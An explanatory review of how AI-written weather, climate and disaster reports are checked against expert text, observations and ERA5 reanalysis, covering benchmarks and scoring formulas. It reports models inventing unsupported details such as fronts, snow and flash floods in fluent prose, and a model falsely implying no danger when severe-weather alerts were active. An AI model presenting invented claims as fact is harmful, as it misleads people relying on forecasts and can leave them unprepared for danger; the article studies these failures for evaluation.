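# Checking AI-Written Reports in the Physical Sciences Against Observational Data

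## What a generated report claims and what data can say about it

Language models now write reports in the physical sciences, including weather discussions, diagnoses of climate anomalies, and summaries of ocean conditions. Checking such a report against observational data means testing whether measurements, or reconstructions built from them, support each of its statements. This matters because a model can describe a weather front that never existed in fluent, technically worded prose. Most published tests deal with weather and climate, where data are public and plentiful and human experts write the same kind of document every day.

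The main test case is the forecast discussion, a forecaster's written account of the expected weather and the reasons for it. Each local office of the US National Weather Service publishes one, called an Area Forecast Discussion, at least twice a day. *WFO Public Weather Forecast Products Specifications* (2020), the agency's governing instruction, gives the discussion's main purpose as explaining the scientific rationale behind a forecast. A discussion should identify the most significant weather of the next seven days, review the large-scale (or synoptic) pattern, and give the expected start and end of rain or snow. It should also explain which computer forecast looks most correct and why, and how confident the team is. An optional section holds climate records. A discussion therefore mixes temperatures that anyone can look up with forecasters' judgements that are not recorded anywhere else.

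### How a model comes to write one

The input models receive varies a great deal between studies. A model given just a prompt (a place, a date and an instruction to write) can draw only on its training text, so it describes weather typical of weather discussions.

Some teams give the model numbers to write from. *AFDBench* (Singh, Luitel and colleagues, 2026) pairs 7,732 human-written discussions with structured files from WeatherNext 2, Google's AI forecasting system. Each file gives the surface temperature, wind, humidity, pressure and precipitation for one location at one time, plus a few values from higher in the atmosphere. In an example for Louisville, Kentucky, the file includes a temperature of 68.2 °F, a southwest wind and a pressure of 1014.5 hPa. From this file, the model wrote a discussion that described temperatures in the mid to upper 60s, mostly clear skies and a weak, dry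 boundary lying across the area.

Other studies give the model images. *SynopticBench* (Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal, 2026) uses maps of pressure patterns, temperature and wind from a US forecast model, with a yellow box marking the target office. Covering many forecast hours this way soon requires more separate images than a model can take in. *The promising potential of vision language models* (2025), from the UK Met Office, avoids this problem by encoding the gridded forecast as video. A fine-tuned Amazon Nova Lite 1.0 model then uses the video to write text forecasts like the Shipping Forecast.

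The newest systems fetch their own evidence. *Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, meaning a language model that can run code and act on the results. Given a date, the agent writes Python to retrieve and plot weather fields, inspects the plots, and repeats this for up to 13 turns before it submits a discussion. The software rejects any discussion submitted before the model has successfully retrieved both current and forecast data, but this rule can't guarantee that the discussion is based on those data.

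### The kinds of claim in a report

A claim is one statement that a reader can judge true or false on its own. A sentence often contains several claims, and how a checker divides it can change the result. The sample report that Yu and colleagues print, written by Qwen3.8-27B after they trained it, ends with a long summary sentence that puts storms over the Plains and pleasant weather in the South. One model judge (a language model that grades another model's text) marked the whole sentence as supported by the human discussion for that day. Another judge treated the clause about the South as a separate claim and marked it false.

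Claims also differ in what it takes to test them. In the table below, the value, feature, cause and forecast examples are adapted from that sample report, and the record example comes from *Reanalysis* (2026), an explainer by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The index example is made up. Niño 3.4 is a climate index, which is a number with a fixed definition that summarises a pattern. It measures how far sea surface temperature in one part of the equatorial Pacific departs from its average.

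| Type of claim | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Twelve-hour rainfall has reached 50–70 mm over the southern Plains | The same quantity for that place and time |
| Feature and its place | A surface low sits near the border between the northern Plains and Canada | A pressure map, and a rule for what counts as a low |
| Index | The Niño 3.4 index stands at +1.2 °C | The index's definition and the data that go into it |
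| Trend or record | 2025 was Europe's third-warmest year since 1940 | A long series, made the same way throughout |
| Cause | Cool air behind the front is holding down afternoon temperatures | Grounds for thinking the afternoons would otherwise have been warmer |
| Forecast | The low will move east towards the Great Lakes within 48 hours | The outcome, once the 48 hours are over |

A single sentence often contains claims from two rows. A forecast that cool air will keep Friday's temperatures down predicts low temperatures and explains them by the cool air. Friday's thermometer readings can check the prediction but not the explanation.

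### Observations and reanalysis

An observation is a measurement from an instrument such as a weather station, balloon, buoy, radar or satellite. Observations are a checker's most direct evidence of the weather, but their coverage is patchy and they contain errors. For example, if a report describes a trough five kilometres above the Canadian prairies at a particular hour, few instruments will have sampled that air at the time.

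Reanalysis fills the gaps with a gridded reconstruction of past weather or ocean conditions. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* describes how scientists produce one. They start from an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment and run a weather model forward for a short time. Then they compare that short forecast with observations from the same period and correct it. NCAR, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, explains that the correction weights the forecast and observations by their respective uncertainties. The corrected state becomes the starting point for the next short forecast, and the process repeats through the decades.

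In this procedure, a reading at one station also adjusts the estimates around it, because the system accounts for how errors in different variables are correlated. The producers use the same version of the model and blending method throughout, since a software upgrade partway through could introduce a spurious change in climate into the record.

Most checks of weather reports use ERA5, ECMWF's global reanalysis, as their reference. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that ERA5 provides hourly data from 1940 onwards on a grid of about 31 km, with 137 vertical levels and a delay of five days. For the ocean, ECMWF's *New ORAS6 ocean reanalysis supporting forecasting and climate monitoring* describes a separate reanalysis that will eventually run from 1950 to the present.

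ERA5 appeals to people who check reports because it has a value for every grid cell and every hour, while a station archive has rainfall data only where someone installed a gauge. Its temperature, wind, humidity and pressure data are also physically consistent, so a program can look for a front, which shows up in several variables at once, without combining archives. The data cover a long enough period to test claims about records too. ECMWF's ranking of 2025 includes the phrase "since 1940" because ERA5 begins that year, and a generated report that omits the phrase makes a broader claim than the data can support.

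ERA5 is still an estimate. It is less certain where observations are sparse, and it can miss extremes. For Storm Egon in January 2017, it gave a peak gust of 32.7 m/s, while the observed maximum was 40.6 m/s.

### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

A report can go wrong in two separate ways. It can lack faithfulness, which is agreement with the data its writer used, or factual accuracy, which is agreement with what happened in the world. For example, if the forecast data show rain in Ohio on Saturday and contain nothing about wind gusts, a report that forecasts gusts there is unfaithful to the data even if gusts occur.

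| | It happened | It did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **In the writer's data** | The report has rain on Saturday, and it rains. Faithful and accurate. | The report has rain on Saturday, and the day stays dry. Faithful to a bad forecast, wrong about the world. |
| **Not in the writer's data** | The report adds gusts of 40 mph, and a station records 40 mph. Invented, and true by luck. | The report adds gusts of 40 mph, and the air stays calm. Invented and false. |

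A checker who has only the input data will miss an error that the report copied from it, such as a forecast of a dry Saturday when it actually rained. If the report mentions a gust that was not in the input but happened to occur, a checker who has only observations will accept the claim and have no warning that the model may invent another.

The generated Louisville discussion seems to contain a true statement with no basis in the input. It mentions a weak, dry boundary, as does the human discussion, but the input file describes one place at one time, and a boundary is a line across a region. The model's reasoning even placed a surface low in the Ozarks, several hundred kilometres away, which can't be inferred from a thermometer reading in Louisville. Louisville was not one of the two offices that Singh and colleagues kept out of training, so the model may have seen the human discussion before.

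Their scores show how far apart different kinds of agreement can lie. After training, their Qwen2.5-7B model reached 0.940 out of 1 on a measure of fidelity to the input, which checks temperature, wind direction and whether pressure is high or low. Only about 14% of the numbers in the human discussions turned up in the model's. A forecaster writes about a week of weather and the model had a single six-hour step, so it could be faithful to everything it had and still miss most of what the forecaster wrote. (The fidelity check is also lenient: any one number close to the input temperature earns full marks for temperature.)

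Yu and colleagues designed their test to rule out forecast error relative to ERA5. When their agent asks for a forecast, an "oracle" returns the ERA5 data for the future date, which are an estimate of what actually happened. If the report departs from those data, the agent has either misread them or misdescribed them. But Yu and colleagues score the report against a human discussion issued on the day, by people who could not see the future. The sample report predicts that the Southeast will stay largely dry, while the human discussion predicts rain and a threat of severe storms there. Yu and colleagues count this as a consequential regional error, and it may be one, but the human forecast could have been wrong instead. Rain gauge data would show which forecast was right about the rain.

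The word "hallucination" blurs these distinctions because researchers define it differently. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), applies it to content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), which tests models across nine tasks, uses two standards. When the model has to write from a supplied text, any fact that does not follow from that text counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct. For other tasks, the standard is established knowledge of the world. The lucky gust is a hallucination only under the first standard. For weather reports, it is more useful to limit the word to statements that the model presents as fact but made up, with no basis in its input or in the world. The dry Saturday then counts as an ordinary forecast error, and the lucky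 gust as a failure of faithfulness.

### Supported, contradicted and unverifiable claims

A checker comparing a claim with data can reach one of three verdicts. The data support the claim if they show it to be true and contradict it if they show it to be false. Otherwise, the claim is unverifiable. Yu and colleagues use the same three categories, which they label supported, refuted and neutral, with the human discussion as the evidence.

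The third verdict, neutral or "unverifiable", depends on the evidence used as well as the claim, so a report that uses it should name that evidence. Readers can easily mistake it for a mild form of "false". In the sample report, the judge GPT-OSS-120B marked four claims as supported, one as refuted and four as neutral. The neutral claims contain nearly all the hard numbers, including a surface low of about 1008 hPa, jet-stream winds near 65 m/s and the rainfall of 50–70 mm. The human forecaster was writing for a general reader and had no reason to mention any of them. ERA5 has fields for all three, so checking against it could turn most of the neutral labels into firm verdicts within minutes.

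Experts can disagree about which label a claim should get. Yu and colleagues had three meteorologists label the same 100 claims under the same definitions. Each pair chose the same label for 46% to 57% of the claims and gave opposite verdicts on 10% to 14%. Much of this disagreement probably comes from wording that a forecaster can read in more than one way.

Readers can't tell from the wording whether a language model read a claim off a map or made it up, because it writes both with the same grammar, vocabulary and confidence. Higgins and colleagues tested the model LLaMA-3.2-11B by giving it its instructions without the weather maps. This "blind" version scored 0.110 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word sequences shared with the expert's text, against 0.104 for the ordinary untuned model with the maps. Their scores from a model judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, were 0.257 and 0.262, a gap within the margin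 of error. A small model of that generation may get little out of a weather map in any case, but nobody could have told from these scores which text was written with the maps. On METEOR, another word-matching measure, the highest score went to a real expert discussion of a different day's weather, picked at random from the same office and month.

Training can improve how a report sounds more than it improves the content. Singh and colleagues rewarded their model partly for its format and professional vocabulary. Its score for using terms such as "trough", "ridge" and "advection" where the human writer used them rose from 0.318 to 0.619, but the share of the human's numbers that it reproduced didn't improve.

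*Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might threaten the coast with a "sting jet", a narrow streak of violent wind. The graphic was meteorologically inaccurate, and it took a meteorologist to notice.

### From a single outlook to large benchmarks

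*Pixels and Predictions* (Lawson, Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of the whole task. In October 2023, the team showed GPT-4V, OpenAI's first public model that could take in images, a series of charts from two US forecast models. They asked it for a severe-weather outlook like those of the Storm Prediction Center, the federal office that forecasts tornadoes, hail and damaging winds. The regions GPT-4V named resembled those in the official outlook, although it missed a thunderstorm risk in the Southeast. A tornado occurred in western Illinois, and Illinois was among the states it had listed. Its reasoning was much worse. Earlier in the conversation, it had described rain in the eastern US that the charts did not show, and it repeatedly treated disagreement between the two forecast models as a sign of dangerous weather, when disagreement shows only that the forecast is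 uncertain. The team compared it to a student hiding a lack of knowledge behind a mass of regurgitated material. The test covered only one outlook for one day, the team judged it by eye, and other models have long since overtaken GPT-4V.

Testing has since moved to large benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases that anyone can use to score a model. SynopticBench contains 1,367,041 discussions from ten years of forecasts. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Luna, Kimi-K3 and other 2026 models on 197 weather events. Nobody can read every report at that scale, so checking can no longer rely on people inspecting each one, as it did in 2023.

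One approach is to compare the generated report with an expert's report on the same case, or to ask experts for their opinion of it. Another is to split the report into claims and test each one against measurements or reanalysis. A third is to compute the results with ordinary software first and have the language model write only from those results.

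## Judging a report against expert writing and expert opinion

One reason to use experts as the standard is that they choose which features are worth writing about. At any hour there are dozens of troughs, ridges and fronts over North America, and a program could list them all from ERA5. A forecaster in Columbia, South Carolina, picks out the one or two that will decide the weather there over the next two days. Suppose a generated report for Columbia describes a real trough over Oregon but leaves out the ridge overhead. Every sentence in the report is true, so a check against measurements will find no errors, but a comparison with the Columbia forecaster's discussion will show that the ridge is missing.

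Experts also publish writing that nobody has to commission. The Iowa Environmental Mesonet, a public archive, stores the discussions that National Weather Service offices publish. Higgins and colleagues call the shortage of good text to pair with weather data one of the field's largest bottlenecks, and they propose using this archive to get around it. When a discussion includes judgements that no dataset records, an expert's opinion may be the only standard for checking them.

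The hard part is scoring how well a report agrees with the expert. Two forecasters can describe the same map with few words in common, and a model can copy a forecaster's phrasing while describing the opposite of what the map shows. Timothy Higgins, who led the SynopticBench work, says in UVA Research News' *Can AI Explain the Weather?* (2026) that a model has to "identify the right atmospheric features and put them in the right place."

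### SynopticBench and the SPACE score

To build SynopticBench, Higgins and colleagues took 14,159 runs from 2016 to 2025 of the Global Forecast System, the US weather model used to make their maps. They paired each run with the discussion closest in time from each of 117 offices, for a total of 1,367,041 discussions.

Much of a forecast discussion covers things that the researchers' maps don't show, so they filtered the text. They kept only sentences with terms such as "trough", "ridge" or "cold front", deleted those that name a different forecast model or describe surface pressure systems, and dropped everything after the first mention of a day more than two days ahead. This left 457,230 training samples. Reports are therefore judged against excerpts about large-scale weather, which mostly leave out the forecaster's remarks on fog or thunderstorms.

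Their score, SPACE (Synoptic Phenomena Alignment and Coverage Evaluation), ignores wording and compares which pressure systems the two texts mention, and where. It works in four steps:

1. **Find the pressure terms.** The program looks for "low pressure", "high pressure", "trough" and "ridge" in both texts. A trough counts as low pressure and a ridge as high pressure. "Shortwave trough", a smaller feature, doesn't count.
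2. **Attach places.** Each term goes with any place that follows it in the sentence. "A ridge over the Southeast" becomes one object, with the sign "high" and the place "Southeast".
3. **Relate the places.** A three-level tree of North American place names links terms that overlap, so "the Rockies" can match "Colorado". Two places under the same parent can also match, unless the parent is something as large as the Midwest.
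4. **Match the objects.** Objects in related places form a group. If any object in a group has the same sign as an object in a related place in the other text, the groups match, and all their objects count as matched.

The program then calculates two numbers. The match score, $s_m$, compares the balance of lows and highs among the matched objects:

$$s_m = 1 - \left| \frac{L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{model}} + H_{\text{model}}} - \frac{L_{\text{expert}}}{L_{\text{expert}} + H_{\text{expert}}} \right|$$

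Here $L$ and $H$ are the numbers of matched lows and highs in each text. The coverage ratio, $r_c$, is the share of all pressure objects that found a match, where $N$ is the total number in the two texts together:

$$r_c = \frac{L_{\text{model}} + H_{\text{model}} + L_{\text{expert}} + H_{\text{expert}}}{N}$$

The SPACE score is $s_m \times r_c$.

In one of the team's examples, the two texts contain four pressure objects between them. Two of the four match, so $r_c = 2/4 = 0.5$. Both matched objects are highs, so the share of lows among matched objects is 0 in each text, and $s_m = 1 - |0 - 0| = 1$. The score is $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

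A report can also lose marks through $s_m$. Suppose the model's report mentions a trough over the Southeast, and the forecaster's mentions the same trough and a ridge arriving behind it. All three objects are in one area, so $r_c = 1$. Lows make up all of the model's objects but half of the forecaster's, so $s_m = 1 - |1 - 0.5| = 0.5$, and the report again scores 0.5.

SPACE accounts for hallucination through coverage. $N$ increases without a new match when the model invents a trough or omits a ridge. Unfortunately, the same happens when the model describes a real trough that the forecaster didn't think worth mentioning. In another example, the forecaster wrote only about shortwave troughs and the model described larger systems, so the score defaulted to 0. Higgins and colleagues accept that some of the generated text was accurate, but argue that it wasn't relevant enough for the forecaster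 to include.

### What SPACE catches and what it misses

In a real case from the benchmark, the forecaster for Columbia described a ridge in the area, while a fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model, described a trough over the southeastern United States. SPACE gave the model's report a 0. The same model's report for Tucson, Arizona, put high pressure in the right region and scored 1. Ordinary word-matching measures showed no clear difference in quality between the two reports.

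The Columbia report also mentioned an inch of snow, which could not have come from the maps the model had. SPACE did not deduct points for this because it scores one kind of feature at a time. If the model had written "ridge" instead of "trough", the report could have earned a perfect score despite the unsupported mention of snow.

The table gives some of the 2026 results. "Climatology" is the randomly picked real discussion from the same office and month, and "blind" again means without the maps.

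| Source of the text | ROUGE-L | Model judge | SPACE, one office | SPACE, all offices pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B, untuned | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B, blind | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

No model beat climatology on SPACE-aggregate, a score from Higgins and colleagues that pools the pressure objects from every office for one forecast before scoring them. This is weak evidence for the interpretation in UVA Research News that models still struggle to describe all the important weather across a large region, though that may well be true. The pool contains so many discussions that nearly every object has a match, and coverage was above 0.92 for every system in the test. The score therefore depends mostly on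 the balance of lows to highs across the country, which a set of real discussions from the right month will get roughly right whatever the weather is doing.

The result also applies only to pressure systems. When the team ran SPACE on temperature terms, mostly fronts, fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 0.47 on the pooled measure and climatology scored 0.40.

The scores for single offices are more informative about the models. All four fine-tuned models beat climatology there, though the best reached only 0.26. The blind LLaMA model scored higher than the version with maps because it named more systems in likely places, so more of its pressure objects were matched (coverage of 0.35 against 0.19). But its match score was 0.50, about what random guessing would give, while the version with maps had a match score of 0.63. The maps therefore helped LLaMA tell highs from lows.

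Word overlap badly underrates the strongest model. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the lowest ROUGE-L score of any system tested, but the highest score from the model judge by a wide margin. It hadn't been trained on these discussions, so it didn't write like a forecaster. The judge was Gemini-2.5-Flash, from the same family, so its scores may be biased towards Gemini-3.1-Pro. Higgins and colleagues haven't tested whether forecasters agree with SPACE, and they list expert evaluation as future work.

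### The Zephyrus discussion score

SPACE covers only the terms on its list, whereas Varambally, Fisher and colleagues (2025) compare whole claims in *Zephyrus*. They built an agent that answers weather questions by writing Python and running it on ERA5 data, and a benchmark of 2,230 questions to test it. Three of the 49 task types require a written report: a discussion for the continental United States, a three-month global outlook, and an update on El Niño. The reference reports come from the National Weather Service, its parent agency NOAA and the World Meteorological Organization.

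To score a report, a language model first splits both texts into separate claims. For each claim in the generated report, a model judge estimates how probable each verdict is (supported, refuted or neutral), with the expert's text as the evidence. The three probabilities add up to 1. Precision is then the supported share of the claims on which the expert's text has some bearing:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} p_i(\text{supported})}{\sum_{i \in S} p_i(\text{supported}) + \sum_{i \in S} p_i(\text{refuted})}$$

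The set $S$ contains only claims with a neutral probability below 0.5. Recall runs in the other direction. The judge takes each of the expert's $M$ claims and estimates the probability that the generated report supports it, and recall is the average:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j(\text{supported})$$

The discussion score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one:

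$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

Suppose a report makes ten claims and the judge is certain about each. The expert's text supports three, refutes one and has no bearing on six. Precision is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the expert made twelve claims and the report supports three of them, recall is 3/12 = 0.25, and the discussion score is 0.375.

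If the report also included four invented claims on subjects the expert never mentioned, such as a nonexistent front or a record that nobody set, the judge would mark all four as neutral. Neutral claims fall outside $S$, so the score would still be 0.375. If the formula divided by all the claims instead, precision would drop from 3/10 to 3/14.

Leaving neutral claims out makes sense because experts write briefly, and a model with access to ERA5 can add plenty of true detail. Counting that detail as errors would teach a model to be vague. SPACE instead deducts marks for anything the expert didn't mention. Neither formula can distinguish a true addition from an invented one, because the expert's text doesn't contain that information. The Zephyrus formula also rewards length, since an extra claim might match something the expert wrote and lowers the score only if the expert's text refutes it.

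The best system was an agent running GPT-5.2 that could look at its results and revise its code. It scored 0.27 overall on written reports and 0.43 on discussions for the continental United States. Varambally and colleagues count a report as correct only if it scores above 0.5. On the three-month global outlooks, every model failed completely. The agent could read the data, since it answered 90.4% of location questions correctly. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, and a current one would probably do better.

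Some of the shortfall must come from the agent's data and forecasting tool. The data covered temperature, pressure, wind and humidity, but not rainfall or sea surface temperature. The global outlook has to cover precipitation, and experts rely heavily on ocean temperatures when they write El Niño updates. The forecasting tool was reliable for two weeks at most, while the official outlook covers three months. A meteorologist with the same data and tool might not have matched the official outlook either.

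The comparison between the agent and a language model with no data is also unreliable. The agent scored much higher, but the model was prompted to answer in one or two sentences, which can't cover much of an expert's full discussion.

### Scoring topic by topic

Experts can also decide in advance what kinds of claim matter. In *WeatherSyn*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to write four-day forecasts for 31 US cities from ERA5 maps. For the scoring, experts defined eight aspects of the weather, including temperature, wind, fronts and pressure systems, and listed categories of claim within each, with keywords and example phrases. A second model, Qwen-2.5-72B, records which categories appear in a report for each day. A program then compares that record with the one for the human report.

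The extraction step seems reliable. Trained annotators corrected the model's output on 1,292 human-written reports, and the original output had an F1 of 94% against the corrected version. For the generated reports, the team also ran a second extractor, Llama-3.3-70B, and had people resolve the disagreements between the two. This changed no system's score by more than 0.01.

It is less clear what the score measures. The score compares categories rather than figures, so "highs in the 60s" and "highs in the 80s" may count as the same claim if both describe warming. It also weights categories by how common they are, and cold fronts make up 81% of the claims about fronts. By a rough calculation that assumes one such claim a day, a program that always wrote "cold front" would score about 0.7 on that aspect, while the best model in the test scored 0.48.

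Gemini-3 Pro Preview scored 0.60 overall, the best version of WeatherSyn scored 0.59, and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.49. In Zheng and colleagues' results, Gemini scored higher than WeatherSyn on temperature, fronts and events, although they write that their model beats every closed model on every aspect.

A bigger problem is that the prompt listed the aspects the human forecaster had discussed each day, though it didn't give their values. Zheng and colleagues did this so that the two reports would cover the same aspects and their claims would be comparable. When they trained and tested the model without the list, only 16% of the aspects it wrote about matched the forecaster's, compared with 94% with the list. Without it, the model wrote mostly about pressure systems, fronts and weather events, and hardly ever about temperature or wind.

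That matters because selecting topics was the main reason for using experts. A score of 0.6 measures how well a model fills in topics that somebody else chose, and this model was bad at choosing them on its own.

### Model judges and human experts

Model judges could come closer to an expert's opinion. They can read a whole report, follow its argument, and grade thousands of reports cheaply. Zheng and colleagues had four models (GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-Chat) rank the reports that competing systems wrote for 144 test cases. They asked for rankings because models give inconsistent absolute scores. Three experts then reviewed and corrected the rankings, with the human-written reports available for reference.

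The judges ranked WeatherSyn's best version first for factual consistency in 33% of cases and Gemini-3 Pro Preview first in 24%. The experts' corrections were small but removed this lead, leaving each model first in 29% of cases. The experts started from the judges' rankings, which probably influenced their own, so fully independent rankings might have differed more.

*ClimateAgent* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of cooperating agents that downloads climate data, analyses it, draws the figures and writes a report. GPT-4o compared each report with an expert's version and marked it from 1 to 10 for readability, scientific rigour, completeness and visual quality. Experts then marked the same reports, and the team calculated the average absolute difference between their marks and GPT-4o's.

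| Subject of the report | ClimateAgent's score | Next-best system's score | Average gap between expert and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 8.57 | 7.87 | 0.33 |
| Heatwaves | 9.15 | 8.30 | 0.43 |
| Sea surface temperature | 8.88 | 8.10 | 0.48 |
| Tropical cyclones | 7.85 | 2.65 | 0.48 |
| Extreme precipitation | 8.43 | 5.58 | 0.55 |
| Atmospheric rivers | 7.32 | 6.78 | 1.92 |

In five subjects the gap was about 0.3 to 0.55 points, which Li and colleagues reasonably call high agreement. The gap was far larger for atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. The team looked at two of those reports in detail. In one, the map of how often atmospheric rivers occurred left out the main band and its hotspots, although the text around it was well organised and used the right terms. The expert thought the missing band weakened, and perhaps destroyed, the basis for the whole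 interpretation. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's scoring put too much weight on a coherent story.

A gap of 1.92 points is more than three times ClimateAgent's lead over the next system on atmospheric rivers, so GPT-4o's marks can't show which system is better at them. This failure also matters because a checker needs to catch fluent descriptions of features that aren't in the figure.

A report can get high marks for rigour without anyone having traced its claims to data. Li and colleagues present a ClimateAgent report on heavy rain around Hong Kong in September 2023 as an example of the system's versatility. The report lists hourly ERA5 rainfall as its data, but it also describes flash-flood warnings along tributaries and overwhelmed drains in suburban Foshan. Rainfall totals can't show either, and the report cites no other source for them.

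### Complete reports and grounded reports

*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, October 2026) separates how complete a report looks from how well grounded it is, two qualities that a single mark tends to blur. It examines situation reports, the dated updates that humanitarian agencies issue during a disaster, and covers 121 human reports and 261 generated ones on two hurricanes, a cyclone, an earthquake and a flood. Two DeepSeek V4 models wrote the generated reports from samples of up to 400 tweets a day.

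To measure completeness, Kumar used professional reports to draw up a list of 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, damage, access problems and funding. A model judge marks each kind as absent (0), partial (0.5) or present (1), and completeness is the average. On Cyclone Idai, with Gemini-3.7-Flash as the judge, the best set of machine reports scored 0.827 and the human reports 0.821, a difference far too small to be meaningful. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the judge, the human reports scored higher, at 0.845 to 0.819. With either judge, the machine reports looked about as complete as the professional ones, but the prompt for the best set had helped by listing all 15 kinds of information and asking for them as headings.

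Grounding concerns where a report's contents come from and whether they match the record. Kumar tested it without a judge, using a simple program that extracts the numbers from each text. The machine reports reproduced 11.0% of the same day's official figures for Cyclone Idai, 5.4% for Hurricane Irma and 8.9% for Hurricane Maria. A report could have a full casualties section but contain few of the official numbers.

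The models invented few of their figures. Between 85% and 90% of the figures in the machine reports also appeared in that day's tweets, and 24 of the 25 matches that Kumar checked by hand were genuine. Most of the official figures were not in the tweets. The program found 14% to 20% of them there, but that is too high, because only 4 of the 25 matches that Kumar checked were more than coincidence. The machine reports were largely faithful to a poor source, and a better model couldn't have recovered figures missing from its input. Kumar also points out that a figure missing from the official report is unverified rather than false.

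Two of the standard measures also did badly here. BERTScore, which compares texts by the meanings of their words in context, fell as completeness rose for all three storms, partly because longer reports were more complete but scored lower. Ratings from a model judge, which scored each report's usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility, correlated positively with completeness for Idai and negatively for the two hurricanes, but none of these correlations was statistically significant.

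Kumar then checked the completeness judges by marking 100 items without seeing their answers. The four judges' marks matched Kumar's 79% to 91% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. GPT-5.6-Luna's kappa was 0.76 on the professional reports but only 0.47 on the machine-written ones, so a judge that does well on human text may do worse on generated text. These figures depend on one person's marks for one disaster, and other experts might have marked differently. The three meteorologists who labelled claims for Yu and colleagues agreed with each other only about half the time, so no judge could match all three on every claim.

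### Agreement with the expert and agreement with the weather

Every score so far that compares a report with an expert's text can mislead, because the forecaster may have been wrong. A report that repeats the forecaster's error can then score higher than one that describes the atmosphere correctly.

SynopticBench offers some support for the objection. A real discussion of the wrong day's weather beat every model on both the pooled SPACE score and METEOR, so a text can score well partly by resembling what forecasters in that place usually write. The references also contain information that the models never had. Forecasters consult several computer forecasts, and deleting the sentences that name the ones the models weren't given doesn't remove their influence from the remaining text.

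In what looks like a direct test of whether better data improves reports, Varambally and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-OSS-120B the true future data from ERA5 instead of a forecast. Its score rose from 60.5% to 83.2% on medium-difficulty questions but fell from 37.8% to 34.7% on hard tasks, which include the written reports. One could conclude that knowing the weather perfectly brings a report no closer to the expert's.

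This result is weak evidence about written reports, because six of the nine kinds of hard task don't involve writing one. The 37.8% score is also odd, because three ordinary runs of the same model scored between 24.3% and 28.7% on hard tasks. The location accuracy and distance error listed with it are identical to those the team reports for GPT-5-Mini, so the comparison may combine results from two models. Compared with the ordinary runs, the true data improved the model's score.

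How serious the objection is depends on the claim. Higgins and colleagues limited their test to large-scale patterns within 48 hours, where forecasts are dependable. A forecaster who writes that a ridge will cover the Southeast tomorrow is nearly always right, but the best model scored only 0.26 out of 1 for single offices, so forecasters' mistakes can't explain much of the shortfall. Those mistakes also affect every model's score in much the same way, so over thousands of discussions they shouldn't change which model ranks first. A model trained on the same archive is an exception, because it may have learned the forecasters' habits along with their skill.

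The reply is weaker for longer-range forecasts, where forecasters are wrong more often, and for small features that they describe only loosely. It fails altogether for claims about things the expert didn't mention. Checking those claims requires data, which is why Varambally and colleagues also wrote code to test claims against ERA5, and why AFDBench scores a report against its input file. For example, the forecaster in Columbia had no reason to write that it wouldn't snow, but anyone could have quickly checked the model's inch of snow by looking up the temperature and precipitation for those two days.

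## Checking each claim against measurements and reanalysis

A checker can use temperature and precipitation records to determine whether it snowed in Columbia, even though the forecaster never mentioned snow. The best argument for checking claims against data is that the evidence doesn't depend on what an expert chose to write about. Measurements and reanalysis can show that a front in the model's report did not exist, confirm a true detail the forecaster left out, and reveal when the forecaster was wrong.

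The other advantage is that anyone can run the check again. If two programs disagree about the rainfall in Oklahoma, they used a different region, period, dataset or formula, and a reader can find the difference in the code. Yu and colleagues instead had three model judges label the same 100 claims, with +1 for supported, 0 for neutral and −1 for refuted. The average label was 0.05 from GPT-OSS-120B, 0.29 from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and 0.57 from Gemma-3-27B, and it is hard to say why the judges differ so much.

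Repeating a check requires saved data. The National Weather Service's public feed of alerts has no long history, so Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, recorded alerts over four days in October 2026 and saved them as 117 cases that other researchers can replay. An official alert was active in 69 of the cases. In 26 of those 69, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly implied that there was no danger when it had no access to the alerts. With the alerts and the same prompt, it never did. But the computer recording the alerts was in sleep mode for 77% of the four days, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, such as those for tornadoes, and nobody can now recover them. ERA5 avoids this problem because it is a permanent archive.

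### From a sentence to a verdict

The checker turns each claim into an operational test, which is a calculation with a fixed variable, region, time, threshold and tolerance. For the claim that Boston will reach the mid 60s on Saturday, the test might be whether the airport's highest temperature that day, local time, was between 63 and 67 °F, give or take a degree. The procedure has seven steps, each with a typical mistake.

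1. Extract the claims. The usual mistake is to miss one or to run two together. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, reduces the risk of missing any by having a model list everything that might be verifiable and filtering the list afterwards. Searching for set phrases works badly. Fadurudeen tried it on the weather advice, and the program found only 4 of the 57 falsely reassuring answers, because none of them stated outright that no alert existed. They just described a calm day.

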